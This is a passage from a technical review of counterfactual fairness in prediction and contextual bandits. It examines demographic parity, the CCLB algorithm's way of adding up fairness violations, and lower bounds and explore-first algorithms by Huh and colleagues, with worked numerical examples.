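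### The assumption about shared causes

The second line of the derivation relies on an assumption that researchers usually make only in randomised trials. Fawkes and colleagues use the law school example to show how strong this assumption is. It implies that if the men who applied to law school had been born female, they would all still have gone to college and taken the admission test, and their grades and scores would have been indistinguishable from those of the women who actually applied. But in the 1950s, most men at college would probably not have gone if they had been women.

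Sex at birth may be close to random in the whole population, but it isn't random among people who have been selected in some way. If women faced more obstacles on the way to law school, the women who applied may have been unusually determined. The noise then has different distributions among male and female applicants, so the second line fails. A recommendation service has the same problem, because its data come only from people who chose to sign up.

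Without the assumption, a counterfactually fair decision can violate demographic parity. Suppose the music service's advertising produced its mix of users, and the service plays jazz to everyone with profile P and folk to everyone with profile Q. Changing a user's sex wouldn't change the profile or the music, so the decisions are counterfactually fair. But 75 per cent of men hear jazz, compared with 25 per cent of women.

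Fawkes and colleagues also worry about how the assumption affects exceptional people. They imagine an applicant who does well despite a disability that halves their study time. In the standard models, they argue, this applicant's counterfactual self would look like an average applicant without the disability, so a fair predictor would treat the applicant as average. Silva disagrees, arguing that a predictor can use both the applicant's actual score and the score they would have had without the disability. If the causal model includes the knowledge that the disability never raises anyone's score, then an applicant with the disability gets at least as high a prediction as one without it who has the same actual score, so the exceptional applicant gets credit.

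### Why demographic parity doesn't imply counterfactual fairness

Suppose a university admits men with profile P and women with profile Q. Half of the applicants of each sex have profile P, the other half have profile Q, and sex doesn't affect which profile an applicant has. The university then admits half of the men and half of the women, so it satisfies demographic parity. But every applicant would have got the opposite decision if their sex had been different.

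Rosenblatt and Witter get around such cases by choosing the causal model themselves. In their proof, they take the output of any predictor that satisfies demographic parity and define it as the hidden noise variable. The new predictor returns this variable. Because sex doesn't affect the variable in this model, changing someone's sex can't change the prediction. In the university example, the hidden variable would be "admitted" or "rejected", and we would assume that it stays the same when we change an applicant's sex.

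Silva objects that this treats a mathematical construct as if it were a real cause. Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge this step. They cite an earlier result that demographic parity doesn't guarantee counterfactual fairness once someone has specified the causal model, and say they consider a designer who may build any model. But the applicants want to know what would have happened to them in the actual world, and Silva is right on this question because the designer's choice of model doesn't affect the answer.

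Silva also gives a less contrived counterexample. Suppose a predictor converts each person's test score into the number of standard deviations above or below the average for their own sex. If scores follow a normal distribution within each sex, the predictions have the same distribution for men and women, so demographic parity holds. Let ρ be the correlation between the scores people would get as men and as women. If a man's prediction is +1, his prediction as a woman would have mean ρ and standard deviation √(1 − ρ²).

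If ρ is 1, his prediction as a woman would also be +1, and the predictor is counterfactually fair. If ρ is 0.5, his prediction as a woman would average 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.87. If ρ is 0, it would be like the prediction for a woman drawn at random. No survey or experiment can measure ρ, because nobody takes the test both as a man and as a woman.

In this example, demographic parity gives counterfactual fairness only if we assume that everyone would keep their rank. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) make this kind of assumption openly in *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning*. They assume that each feature always increases with a single noise term, so a person at the 80th percentile for one group would also be at the 80th percentile for another, and they use this to estimate the person's counterfactual features.

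Rosenblatt and Witter also compared several predictors on the law school data. Two of them, which moved each person's position within their race and sex group to the same position in the whole population, had root mean squared errors of 0.919 and 0.921. The 2017 predictor based on hidden "knowledge" had an error of 0.936 and passed a statistical test for demographic parity. The one based on the part of each score that race and sex don't predict had an error of 0.908 but clearly failed the test.

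The predictor fails demographic parity even though it is counterfactually fair by construction within its own causal model. If the model's assumptions were correct, the derivation above would guarantee demographic parity, so at least one assumption must be wrong. Rosenblatt and Witter likewise conclude that the supposed noise isn't independent of race and sex. Silva objects that we can't learn anything about the definition itself from the results of a misspecified model.

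The experiment also showed that demographic parity doesn't determine how individuals within a group are ranked. Among 40 randomly chosen Black men, the two rank-preserving predictors ranked everyone in the same order as an ordinary predictor with no fairness limit. The "knowledge" predictor also satisfied demographic parity but ordered the same men very differently. A man near the top under one predictor could be near the bottom under another, and a comparison of groups wouldn't show it. Silva attributes such instability largely to how poorly the available features predict law school grades.

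*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) still presents the claim of equivalence as established, despite the reply.

### Limits on expected reward

The derivation doesn't apply to F-UCB's limit, because F-UCB's main formula holds the user's other features fixed. Averaging that limit over men shows how women would do if they had the men's mix of profiles. On the music service, such women would average 0.7, but actual women average 0.5.

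F-UCB would also satisfy a group criterion in one case, which Huang and colleagues don't discuss. If the conditions for their formula hold and nothing in the model causes sex, men and women must have the same mix of features. The second sum in the formula for the averages is then zero, so a limit of 0.10 in every round also keeps the expected averages within 0.10 of each other, provided that men and women arrive in steady proportions.

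Real data often don't fit these conditions. Huang and colleagues used the Adult census records in both of their experiments with videos, and found that a salary below $50,000 was among the features most strongly correlated with gender in those records.

### What makes the guarantee individual

Kusner and colleagues call their definition individual because it compares a person with the same person under another value of the attribute. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) likewise distinguishes counterfactuals about individuals from the effects of interventions on groups. But the probabilities in Kusner and colleagues' definition are for everyone who shares the person's recorded features. *PC-Fairness* (2019), a paper on measuring causal fairness, describes such a calculation as inference about a sub-population.

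Suppose the film service records each user's sex but not their profile. The expected reward is 0.6 for both men and women, so the measured gap is zero. The service therefore satisfies the per-round guarantee in every round, even though each user would do 0.3 better or worse if they were the other sex. When sex is the only recorded feature, the guarantee only compares the average reward for men with the average for women.

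Plecko and Bareinboim object that, under the 2017 definition, differences between individuals can average out to zero among people with the same features. A stricter definition would require the difference to be zero for each person. Silva replies that for predictors the two definitions differ only in "essentially useless scenarios", such as a predictor that uses a separate source of random noise for each sex. The designer decides what goes into a predictor and can leave such noise out.

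That reply doesn't work for rewards. Whether someone enjoys a film depends on tastes that the service never recorded, and those tastes may matter differently for men and women. The designer can't remove them. Silva also says that the 2017 definition was meant for building predictors, not for judging whether an existing outcome is fair. Huang and colleagues applied the idea to expected rewards, which are outside the setting that Silva defends.

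For some decision rules, the individual and distributional definitions are equivalent if the recorded features and the sensitive attribute determine the noise exactly, as in the example with technology channels. *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions* (2024) shows this in its setting. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) make the same assumption in *Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Data Preprocessing* when they define counterfactual fairness for contextual bandits. But their condition concerns the probability of each action. Even if we could infer everything that shaped a user's features, we still wouldn't know the unrecorded tastes that affect the reward.

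A service can make the guarantee more individual by recording more about its users. If the film service started recording profiles, it would find a gap of 0.3 in every round under a policy that had seemed perfectly fair. But F-UCB would then have more averages to learn and would need more data.

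## Allowing violations while the system learns (2025)

In 2025, Chen and colleagues dropped the requirement that every round be fair. Their algorithm, CCLB (constrained causal logistic bandits), may make an unfair decision at any time, but it penalizes unfairness more heavily as violations accumulate. They prove that total unfairness grows more slowly than the number of rounds. In their proof, however, fair rounds offset unfair ones, so an algorithm can meet this standard while treating a third of all applicants unfairly for as long as it runs.

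### Hiring without a known fair choice

Chen and colleagues doubted that anyone could identify a fair choice in advance, because the gap depends on the unknown rewards. They therefore couldn't use the approach that Sanae Amani and colleagues took in 2020 to a similar problem, with nonlinear rewards and an unknown limit on them. The 2020 algorithm starts with decisions that the designer already knows to be safe and uses the results to improve its estimates.

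In their recruitment example, write a for an applicant's sensitive attribute, w for the features that may share hidden causes with it, and m for the intermediate features, such as work experience. The employer sees all three, picks a decision d, such as which post to offer, and later observes a reward of 1 or 0, such as whether the hire worked out. The chance of a reward of 1 is

r(a, w, m, d) = g( θ · f(a, w, m, d) ), where g(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u)).

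Here f is a known function that describes the applicant and the decision with n numbers. θ is a list of n unknown weights, and the logistic function g turns the weighted sum into a probability. The counterfactual gap of decision d is

Δ(d) = r(a, w, m, d) − r(a′, w, m, d),

where a′ is the other value of the attribute, and w and m keep their observed values.

Because g is curved, the same weight on sex can produce different gaps. Suppose a man's weighted sum for one post is 0.8 and would be 0.4 if he were a woman. His chances of success are then 0.69 and 0.60, a gap of 0.09. For an easier post the sums might be 3.0 and 2.6, which give chances of 0.95 and 0.93, a gap of 0.02. With a threshold of 0.05, only the easier post is fair to him.

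The logistic model reduces what the system has to learn. With ten two-valued causes of the reward, F-UCB may have to estimate 1,024 separate averages, while CCLB may have to estimate only about ten weights, or more if the features interact. Men and women share these weights, so results for men also help predict how women would do. But if the true rewards don't follow the logistic formula, the estimated gap can stay wrong no matter how many applicants the employer sees.

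### A price on unfairness

Each round of CCLB goes as follows.

1. It fits the weights to all earlier rewards by maximum likelihood.
2. It forms a confidence set of all weights that fit the data nearly as well. With probability at least 1 − α, this set contains the true weights in every round.
3. From this set, it picks the weights that give the highest expected reward for any available decision.
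4. Using those weights, it chooses the decision with the highest value of r̂(d) − φ·( |Δ̂(d)| − τ ), where r̂ and Δ̂ are the estimated reward and gap, and φ is the current price of unfairness.
5. It adds (ρ/√T)·( |Δ̂(d)| − τ ) to the price, where T is the total number of rounds, and keeps the result between 0 and a cap, ρ.

The penalty starts at zero, rises after an estimated violation, and falls after a round in which the estimated gap was below the threshold.

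The confidence set is very wide at first. With five weights, a bound of 5 on the length of θ, and 95 per cent confidence, the set given by the published formula includes the case where every weight is zero until about round 440, however informative the data are. In that case, each applicant would have a 50 per cent chance of success in any post and nobody would have a gap.

CCLB also measures fairness with weights selected for their high predicted reward. Suppose a man's true chance of success is 0.70 and would be 0.45 if he were a woman. The confidence set might also contain weights that put these chances at 0.75 and 0.74. CCLB selects those weights because 0.75 is higher than 0.70. It then estimates the gap at 0.01 instead of 0.25, so it detects no violation and lowers the penalty for violations.

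Chen and colleagues' proof requires errors in estimating the counterfactual reward to shrink as quickly as errors in estimating the observed one. Huh and colleagues later showed that this can fail without a coverage condition. The proof also assumes that the optimistic weights overestimate the reward of every decision, for both values of the attribute, but step 3 ensures only that the highest estimated reward is at least as high as the highest true reward.

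### The margin the algorithm needs

The cap on the penalty weight comes from an assumption known as Slater's condition. For every applicant, some mix of decisions must have an average absolute gap of at most τ − δ, for a fixed δ > 0. An average can't be lower than its smallest member, so every applicant must have at least one decision with an absolute gap of at most τ − δ. Taking absolute values before averaging also prevents a coin toss between gaps of +0.3 and −0.3 from counting as fair, as it would under the limit on a policy's expected gap.

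The employer needs a lower bound on δ, because ρ must be at least 2/δ, but doesn't need to know which decision is fair. If τ is 0.10, δ can be at most 0.10, so ρ must be at least 20. *A Simple Reduction Scheme for Constrained Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Contexts* (2026) describes a 2023 method for bandits with long-term limits that also needs the margin in advance. It credits Guo and Liu (2024) with the first results in its setting that don't assume Slater's condition. Ignoring constants and logarithms, their regret and violation bounds are on the order of T^(3/4), or 1,000 over 10,000 rounds.

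To see how the price works once learning is complete, suppose all applicants are alike, τ is 0.10, and the employer knows the reward and gap for each of two posts.

| Post | Expected reward | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Research | 0.70 | 0 |

With T = 10,000 and ρ = 20, the price changes by 0.2 times the amount by which the gap exceeds the threshold. Each applicant sent to sales raises the price by 0.04, and each one sent to research lowers it by 0.02. CCLB ranks research above sales only when the price is above one third.

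The first nine applicants therefore go to sales, which brings the penalty to 0.36. The next two go to research, and the penalty falls to 0.32. From then on, the employer repeatedly sends one applicant to sales and the next two to research. By the end, 3,339 applicants have gone to sales, the unfair post. More data wouldn't have helped them, since the employer knew from the start that research was fair and could have sent everyone there.

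### Three ways to add up violations

Whether CCLB's record in this example is acceptable depends on how we measure it. One option is to count violations, as in the F-UCB experiments. The other two measures add up sizes:

summed excess = Σ max( |Δₜ| − τ, 0 ),

net excess = Σ ( |Δₜ| − τ ),

where Δₜ is the gap of the decision made in round t. The table compares them for three short sequences with τ = 0.10.

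| Gaps in three rounds | Violations | Summed excess | Net excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.15, 0.15, 0.15 | 3 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first sequence has the largest summed excess, and the second has the most violations. Net excess doesn't distinguish the first sequence, in which one person faces a gap three times the threshold, from the third, in which nobody's gap exceeds it.

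A limit on the summed excess still limits how many people can have gaps well above the threshold. If the total is at most 20, no more than 200 people can have gaps that exceed the threshold by 0.10 or more. A limit on the net excess gives no such number, because each person with no gap makes room for more unfairness to someone else. The net excess is zero or less exactly when the average absolute gap over the whole run is at most τ. Fair treatment of the 31st applicant doesn't compensate the 30th for unfair treatment, whereas in a budget, underspending on one day does make up for overspending on another.

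In the hiring example, the violation count is 3,339 and the summed excess is 668, but the net excess is only 1.7 because the price in effect tracks it. At the end of the run, the price is 0.34, which is 0.2 times 1.7. Once the price settles, CCLB keeps the net excess from growing, even as the summed excess rises by 0.2 every three rounds.

The violations can also fall on the same kind of person each time. Suppose every fourth applicant has had a career break, and every applicant could be shown either an unfair post with a gap of 0.30 or a fair one with no gap. The unfair post raises the expected reward by 0.30 for applicants with a career break and by 0.03 for everyone else. If the penalty per unit of gap is between 0.1 and 1, CCLB gives the unfair post to all the applicants with a career break and the fair one to everyone else. The average gap is then 0.075, which is within the threshold,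 so nothing raises the penalty to the level at which applicants with a career break would be treated fairly.

### Which total the proof limits

Chen and colleagues define their violation measure using the positive part, [v]₊ = max(v, 0). Applying it to each round and then adding the results gives the summed excess, while applying it once to the total gives the net excess, with negative totals reported as zero. Their proof supports only a bound on the net excess.

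The proof adds |Δₜ| − τ over all rounds and keeps the negative terms, and Huh and colleagues describe the result as a signed measure. A later step in the paper confirms this. To get from a stricter threshold, τ − ε, back to τ, Chen and colleagues subtract ε once for every round, which gives the correct net excess but can give the wrong summed excess. For gaps of 0.30, 0 and 0, the net excess over a threshold of 0.05 is 0.15. Subtracting 0.05 three times gives 0, the correct net excess over 0.10. The summed excess over 0.05 is 0.25, and the same subtraction gives 0.10 instead of the correct 0.20.

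The regret benchmark also shows that the theorem can't be true of the summed excess. Chen and colleagues compare CCLB with the best mix of decisions whose average absolute gap is at most τ, and call this a stronger form of regret because such a mix can earn more than any single fair decision. In the hiring example, the best mix sends a third of applicants to sales and earns 0.733 per round. An employer who is fair to everyone earns 0.70, and so falls short of the best mix by 333 over 10,000 rounds and by twice that over 20,000. The example satisfies all of the theorem's assumptions, but no algorithm can keep both this regret and the summed excess sublinear in it, even with full information in advance.

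For the net excess, the published bounds are

Regret ≤ Õ( ρ·( nS√T + n²S²κ + √T ) ),

Net excess ≤ Õ( nS√T + n²S²κ + √T ),

where S is the bound on the length of θ and Õ hides constants and logarithms. κ is the largest value of 1/(p(1 − p)) for any applicant and decision, where p is the chance of a reward of 1. It is at least 4, and about 101 if some decision has a 1 per cent chance of success.

The two bounds come from one inequality. For every fixed price φ between 0 and ρ, Chen and colleagues show that the sum regret + φ·(net excess) is at most some B. Setting φ to zero gives the regret bound. Bounding the net excess takes another step, because regret can be negative if an algorithm earns extra reward through unfair decisions. Slater's condition limits this extra reward to 1/δ per unit of net excess. With φ set to ρ, which is at least twice 1/δ, a positive net excess adds at least twice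 as much to the sum as it can subtract through regret, so it can't exceed 2B/ρ. In the hiring example, unfair decisions add only one third of a unit of reward per unit of excess, which is why the price settles near one third.

Both bounds grow more slowly than the number of rounds, so they become informative if the run is long enough. With n = 5, S = 5, κ = 4 and 10,000 rounds, the bound on the net excess is about 5,100 before constants and logarithms, or about half a unit per applicant. With ρ = 20, the regret bound is about 102,000, which is uninformative because regret can't exceed 10,000.

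### What "zero violations" promises

A second version of CCLB uses a stricter threshold, τ − ε, when it sets the penalty for violations. The designer chooses ε, which must be smaller than δ. The bound on the net excess then falls by εT, reaching zero if the run is long enough. Chen and colleagues describe this as achieving "zero cumulative constraint violations".

That phrase means only that the average absolute gap over the run is at most τ, which guarantees very little to an individual applicant. For instance, the first 1,000 applicants could have a gap of 0.30 and the next 9,000 a gap of 0.077. The average is just under 0.10, so the measure is zero even though the first 1,000 people all suffered violations. Tightening makes later decisions fairer than they need to be, which offsets the early unfairness in the total but doesn't help the people who experienced it.

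It also doesn't necessarily end the violations once learning is over. In the hiring example, an ε of 0.02 reduces the share of applicants sent to sales from 33 to 27 per cent. The net excess is then about −198, so the reported total would be zero despite about 2,670 violations. To stop them completely, ε would have to be 0.10, which equals the threshold δ, but the theorem requires ε to be below δ.

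The theorem also requires ε to be large enough to cancel the rest of the bound. If we take only the leading term and set its hidden constant to 1, ε must exceed nS·log T/√T. With n = 5, S = 5 and τ = 0.10, no permitted ε is that large until T reaches about 17 million rounds.

Tightening the threshold also reduces reward. Chen and colleagues show that the best mix under the stricter threshold earns at most εT/δ less than the best mix under the original one. With ε = 0.02, δ = 0.10 and 10,000 rounds, this limit is 2,000, although the loss in the hiring example is only 67. Their main regret bound for this version excludes the loss because it compares the algorithm with the best mix under the stricter threshold. If ε shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, the loss grows no faster than √T, but if ε is fixed, the loss can grow in proportion to T.

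In 2026 the same researchers returned to limits that apply in each round in *Towards Fair Sequential Decision-Making*.

### The simulation and penalised regret

Chen and colleagues tested both versions on artificial data, with τ = 0.2 and runs of up to 10,000 rounds. Each applicant had a two-valued sensitive attribute, one feature that shared a cause with it, and one intermediate feature. The algorithm chose among 20 decisions, each described by a random number. In every round, the researchers redrew the options until at least 12 were fair, so even random choices would have been fair at least 60 per cent of the time. This also excluded applicants with only one or two fair options, who are the hardest to treat fairly.

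They compared CCLB with GLM-UCB, a 2010 algorithm for a broader class of rewards, and OFULog+, a 2024 algorithm for logistic rewards. Neither has a fairness limit, so the comparison can show that accounting for fairness helps, but not that CCLB does it better than another fair algorithm.

Ordinary regret can make an unfair algorithm look good. The researchers therefore also reported penalised regret, which counts the reward from an unfair decision as zero:

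Penalised regret = Σ [ r(xₜ, bₜ) − r(xₜ, aₜ)·Fₜ ],

where bₜ is the best fair decision in round t, aₜ is the one the algorithm chose, and Fₜ is 1 if that choice was fair and 0 if not. The algorithm still learns from the actual reward. In the hiring example, sending someone to sales lowers ordinary regret against the best fair post by 0.10 but adds 0.70 to penalised regret. Over the whole run, CCLB would have an ordinary regret of −334 and a penalised regret of about 2,340.

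No round can reduce penalised regret, so later fair decisions don't cancel earlier unfair ones. In this respect, penalised regret is more informative about individuals than the net excess. But it doesn't account for the size of a violation. With τ = 0.2, a gap of 0.21 adds as much penalised regret as a gap of 0.80 if the best fair decision is equally good in both cases.

OFULog+ had lower ordinary regret than CCLB, as expected, since it could make unfair decisions. GLM-UCB was poor at finding good decisions. Penalised regret for both OFULog+ and GLM-UCB grew almost in proportion to the number of rounds. CCLB's was much lower, and the difference widened in longer runs.

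The best result came from the tightened version with ε = 0.14, which effectively used a threshold of 0.06. Its penalised regret hardly rose as the run length increased from 6,000 to 10,000 rounds, so the extra rounds must have added very few unfair decisions. This is better evidence of fairness to individuals than the theorem provides. The large margin probably helped, since a decision that met the stricter threshold would be a violation only if the estimated gap was wrong by more than 0.14.

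The evidence on cumulative violations is less clear. In the published paper, Chen and colleagues report slightly larger violations for the tightened version than for ordinary CCLB. In their accepted manuscript, the tightened version's violations were much smaller and hardly grew between 2,000 and 10,000 rounds. The published figures could be consistent with the low penalised regret if the tightened version made a few large violations and the ordinary version made many small ones.

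In further runs in the published appendix, with τ = 0.16, raising ε at first reduced violations and increased regret, as expected. But when ε was also 0.16, violations were high. Chen and colleagues say this is because no decision could meet the resulting limit of zero.

The researchers also varied τ without tightening. Violations almost disappeared at τ = 0.86, where nearly every decision is fair. Violations were also fairly low at τ = 0.06, which they attribute to the price rising quickly when most decisions break the limit, making the algorithm more cautious.

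## What observed rewards can reveal about fairness (2026)

A service that has shown a comedy only to men can know exactly how men respond to it and still not know whether the service is treating them fairly, because that depends on how the same men would have responded as women, which the service never sees. CCLB estimates this from observed rewards, but its theory doesn't ensure that those rewards contain the necessary information. Two papers from 2026 add conditions that ensure they do. One of them also proves that without such a condition, losses can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, T, and that even with one they can grow faster than √T.

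### Separate limits on three effects

In *A Causal Decomposition Approach for Fair Contextual Multi-Armed Bandits*, Chen and colleagues limit the direct, indirect and spurious effects of the sensitive attribute separately. The three effects come from work by Junzhe Zhang and Elias Bareinboim in 2018. To see how they differ, suppose the expected reward from a coding tutorial is

0.20 + 0.05·(male) + 0.04·(technology channels followed) + 0.10·(programmer).

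Being male makes a user follow one more channel, but it doesn't make anyone a programmer. Among the service's users, 50 per cent of men are programmers, compared with 20 per cent of women, because the service advertised to men at software conferences and to women elsewhere.

| Effect | Comparison | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | A man, and the same man if he were a woman but followed the same channels | 0.05 |
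| Indirect | A man, and the same man if he followed the channels he would have followed as a woman | 0.04 |
| Spurious | The male users, and the female users if they were men | 0.03 |

Together they make up the 0.12 difference between men's and women's average rewards. *Mind the Gap* (2024) splits the difference between two groups' predictions along the same three routes to measure how much of it arises when a system turns a score into a yes-or-no prediction.

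Setting a separate limit on each effect prevents opposite effects from cancelling out. If a video had a direct effect of +0.08 and an indirect effect of −0.08, the total gap would be zero, so the video would pass any limit on the total but fail a limit of 0.05 on the size of either effect. Unlike the direct and indirect effects, the spurious effect compares male users with other people and doesn't describe what would have happened to any particular man.

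The limits apply in each round, but the algorithm may violate them while it learns. Chen and colleagues prove that regret and cumulative violations both grow more slowly than the number of rounds, for bandits with no assumed formula for the reward and for those with the logistic formula that CCLB uses. Unlike CCLB, the method doesn't need Slater's condition, so it allows for users whose fairest option lies exactly at the limit. In the logistic case it is also much faster, because it updates the weights in a fixed amount of time per round. CCLB refits its weights to all earlier rewards in every round, which means going through about 50 million observations over 10,000 rounds.

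The 2026 method does need more from the data. According to Huh and colleagues, it includes forced exploration, which means choosing some arms regardless of how good they look, and it assumes that each arm on its own provides information about every combination of the unknown weights. No arm meets this strong condition if every video has its own set of weights, because showing the comedy then reveals nothing about the documentary's weights.

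### Two worlds with the same data

Huh and colleagues returned to a single limit on the total gap and asked what the data must contain, at a minimum, for learning to be possible. As in CCLB, the same unknown weights determine actual and counterfactual rewards, so observed rewards can carry information about counterfactual ones. The system takes the counterfactual features as given, so if the designer got the equation for women's channels wrong, observing more rewards wouldn't correct the error.

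They judge an algorithm by its regret against the best fair arm and by its summed excess, and call the total the joint loss. Their first result comes from a small example, put here in terms of videos. Suppose all users are men of one type, the threshold is 0.125, and the service has a comedy and a documentary.

| Video | Chance that a man finishes it | The same man as a woman, world 0 | The same man as a woman, world 1 |
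|---|---|---|---|
| Comedy | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.125 |
| Documentary | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The two worlds differ in one weight, which affects how women respond to the comedy and is multiplied by zero for men. In world 0, both videos are fair and the service should show the comedy, so each time it shows the documentary instead, regret grows by 0.25. In world 1, the comedy has a gap of 0.625, so each showing exceeds the threshold by 0.50.

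Every observation has the same distribution in both worlds, so whatever the service does, it shows the comedy the same number of times on average, m, in each. Its expected regret in world 0 is (T − m)/4, and its expected summed excess in world 1 is m/2. The regret is at least T/6 if m is at most T/3, and otherwise the excess is more than T/6. The service therefore has an expected loss of at least T/6 in at least one of the two worlds, which is about 1,667 over 10,000 rounds and twice that over 20,000.

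Chen and colleagues didn't rule out such cases in 2025. Their theorem on CCLB limits the net excess, in which fair rounds offset unfair ones, but the theorem fails here even with that offsetting. In world 1, showing the comedy adds 0.50 to the net excess and showing the documentary subtracts 0.125. To keep the total at or below zero, the service can show the comedy in at most a fifth of the rounds, which in world 0 would reduce its total reward by 2,000 over 10,000 rounds. Slater's condition holds in both worlds because the documentary has no gap.

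If the service had any women users, it could settle the question by showing the comedy to about ten of them. A woman's chance of finishing it is 0.75 in one world and 0.125 in the other, so the service could almost always tell the two worlds apart by counting how many finish.

### Coverage

Huh and colleagues' condition, which they call coverage, concerns what the service would learn if it picked arms at random. Write φ for the list of features that describe a user and an arm. The condition is that the matrix

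Σ = average of φφᵀ over users and randomly chosen arms

has full rank. In plain terms, there must be no way of changing the weights that would leave every observable reward chance the same. In the two-world example there is one, because the weight for women can change without affecting any man.

The information may come from different arms. If each video has its own weights, random recommendations still reveal them all, as long as the users are varied enough. The condition is therefore weaker than the one Chen and colleagues used in 2026, and services with many unrelated videos can meet it.

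Coverage only ensures that the service can learn what it needs eventually. To measure how quickly, Huh and colleagues define

V⋆ = the largest value of qᵀI⁻¹q over all users and arms.

Here I is the Fisher information, the average information that one random round provides about the weights. The vector q measures how sensitive the estimated quantity is to each weight, and V⋆ takes the worst case over both rewards and gaps. After n random rounds, the standard error of the hardest estimate is roughly √(V⋆/n).

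For example, suppose a service has ten videos and learns a separate average for each sex and video, and suppose all the chances of finishing a video are near one half. V⋆ then depends on how many of the users are women.

| Share of women | V⋆ | Standard error of a gap after 10,000 random rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 10 | 0.03 |
| 10 per cent | 28 | 0.05 |
| 1 per cent | 253 | 0.16 |

Coverage fails when there are no women. It holds when women make up 1 per cent, but 10,000 random recommendations are still too few for the service to check a threshold of 0.10. A weight that is hard to estimate from the data raises V⋆ only if some reward or gap depends on that weight.

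### Why the loss can grow like T^(2/3)

An ordinary bandit algorithm learns about an arm by playing it, so it gets most of its data on the arms it has most reason to play. Under a fairness limit, it may need data from an arm it has little reason to play. Huh and colleagues' second construction has coverage, but only a bad arm provides the missing information.

There are three arms. H has the highest reward but may be unfair. S is always fair and has a slightly lower reward. E is always fair and has a low reward, but only its rewards differ between the two worlds. A number α, which can be arbitrarily small, sets the difference between the worlds. With α = 0.2 and the other settings of the construction at their easiest values, the threshold is 0.025 and the arms look like this:

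| Arm | Observed chance of a reward | Absolute gap in world 0 | Absolute gap in world 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 0.500 | 0 | 0.050 |
| S | 0.495 | 0 | 0 |
| E | about 0.27 | 0 | 0 |

H is the best fair arm in world 0, and S is the best fair arm in world 1. Each of these arms has the same reward distribution in both worlds, so playing them never reveals which world is the real one. E has a 0.269 chance of a reward for every user in world 0. In world 1, the chance is 0.298 for half the users and 0.242 for the other half. The difference between the two halves reaches two standard errors after about 1,000 plays of E, and each play loses about 0.23 in expected reward, or about 230 in total.

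Halving α halves the difference between the worlds, so the service needs four times as many plays of E to find out whether H is fair. In general, it needs on the order of C/α² plays, where C is a constant of the construction that is always within a factor of three of V⋆. Each play incurs a fixed loss, so the total loss from these plays is also on the order of C/α². If the service doesn't find out whether H is fair, it must guess, and a wrong guess incurs a loss on the order of α per round, or αT in all.

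The worst case for the service is the α at which the two costs are equal:

C/α² = αT, so α = (C/T)^(1/3), and both costs equal C^(1/3)·T^(2/3).

With a million rounds and C = 1, α is 0.01. Finding out and guessing each lead to a regret of 10,000, while √T is 1,000. With 10,000 rounds, T^(2/3) is about 464 and √T is 100.

These figures leave out the theorem's constants, which are small. For a million rounds and C = 2, about the smallest value the construction allows, the theorem guarantees a joint loss of only about 230. The result shows how fast the loss must grow in the worst case but doesn't predict the loss of any actual service.

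The hard case also has a very strict threshold, because τ is half of H's gap in world 1 and shrinks with α. At α = 0.01, τ is about 0.00125. A service with a threshold of 0.10 should face much the same difficulty if its best video's gap is either just below or just above 0.10, but Huh and colleagues don't prove this.

A second theorem covers more arms. Several of them have the same high reward, only one of these is fair, and the service has to find it. With K arms and d weights, the joint loss is then at least on the order of

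[ V⋆·min(log K, d) ]^(1/3) · T^(2/3).

The number of arms has little effect on the bound. With 1,000 arms, the logarithm is 6.9, and the resulting factor in the bound is 1.9. According to the paper, the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol helped develop these hard cases and the proofs of the lower bounds.

### Exploring first

Huh and colleagues also give two algorithms that match this rate up to logarithmic factors. Both use an explore-then-exploit approach, in which they first choose arms uniformly at random, estimate the weights from those rounds alone, and then use the estimates to pick arms.

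To pick an arm, Huh and colleagues compute one interval for each arm's reward and another for its gap. They keep every arm whose gap interval overlaps the range from −τ to τ, then choose the one with the highest upper bound on the reward. F-UCB instead rejects any arm whose gap interval extends beyond the threshold. In the earlier example with a threshold of 0.10, it rejected the comedy, whose gap was between 0.04 and 0.12. Huh and colleagues' rule would show the comedy, because it might be fair and had the highest upper bound on the reward.

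*Multi-Armed Bandits with Minimum Aggregated Revenue Constraints* (2025) describes a similar divide in constrained bandit research generally, between pessimistic methods that start from a known safe policy and methods that allow some constraint violations.

The optimistic rule limits the size of a fairness violation. If the intervals are correct, the chosen arm's gap and some fair value lie in the same interval, so the excess is at most the interval's width. The rule never excludes the best fair arm, so the regret in a round is at most the width of the chosen arm's reward interval.

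The first algorithm explores for a fixed number of rounds, m. With probability at least 1 − δ, its regret and its summed excess are each at most

m + 1024·T·√(V⋆·ℓ/m),

where ℓ is a logarithmic factor. The first term is the cost of exploring and the second is the cost of acting on imperfect estimates. Ignoring the constants, a million rounds with V⋆ = 1 call for about 10,000 rounds of exploration, after which the remaining users also cost about 10,000 in total. Choosing the best m requires knowing V⋆, which depends on the unknown weights.

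The second algorithm doesn't need V⋆. It compares the widest interval for the current user with n/T, where n is the number of exploration rounds it has used. In a run of 10,000 rounds with n = 500, it applies its estimates if every interval is narrower than 0.05. Otherwise it shows this user a random arm, explores for another 500 rounds, and re-estimates the weights. By then the limit has risen to 0.10 and the intervals have narrowed. Widths shrink like √(V⋆/n) as the limit grows, so they cross when n is on the order of (V⋆T²)^(1/3), which is also the best fixed length for exploration.

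The algorithm excludes the user who triggered the extra exploration from its estimates, because users with wide intervals are unusual and including them would skew the sample. For the same reason, it schedules the next batch before the users in that batch arrive.

Exploration picks from all the arms with equal probability, including any that earlier data have shown to be unfair, so a user who arrives during a late batch may get a recommendation already known to exceed the threshold. The bound on the summed excess allows for this by assuming that every exploration round is as unfair as possible.

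The constants also make the theory hard to apply. With five weights, V⋆ = 1 and 95 per cent confidence, the recommended exploration phase is longer than the whole run until T reaches nearly 40 million. Both algorithms also require advance knowledge of how strongly the data cover the least visible combination of weights.

### Tests against earlier algorithms

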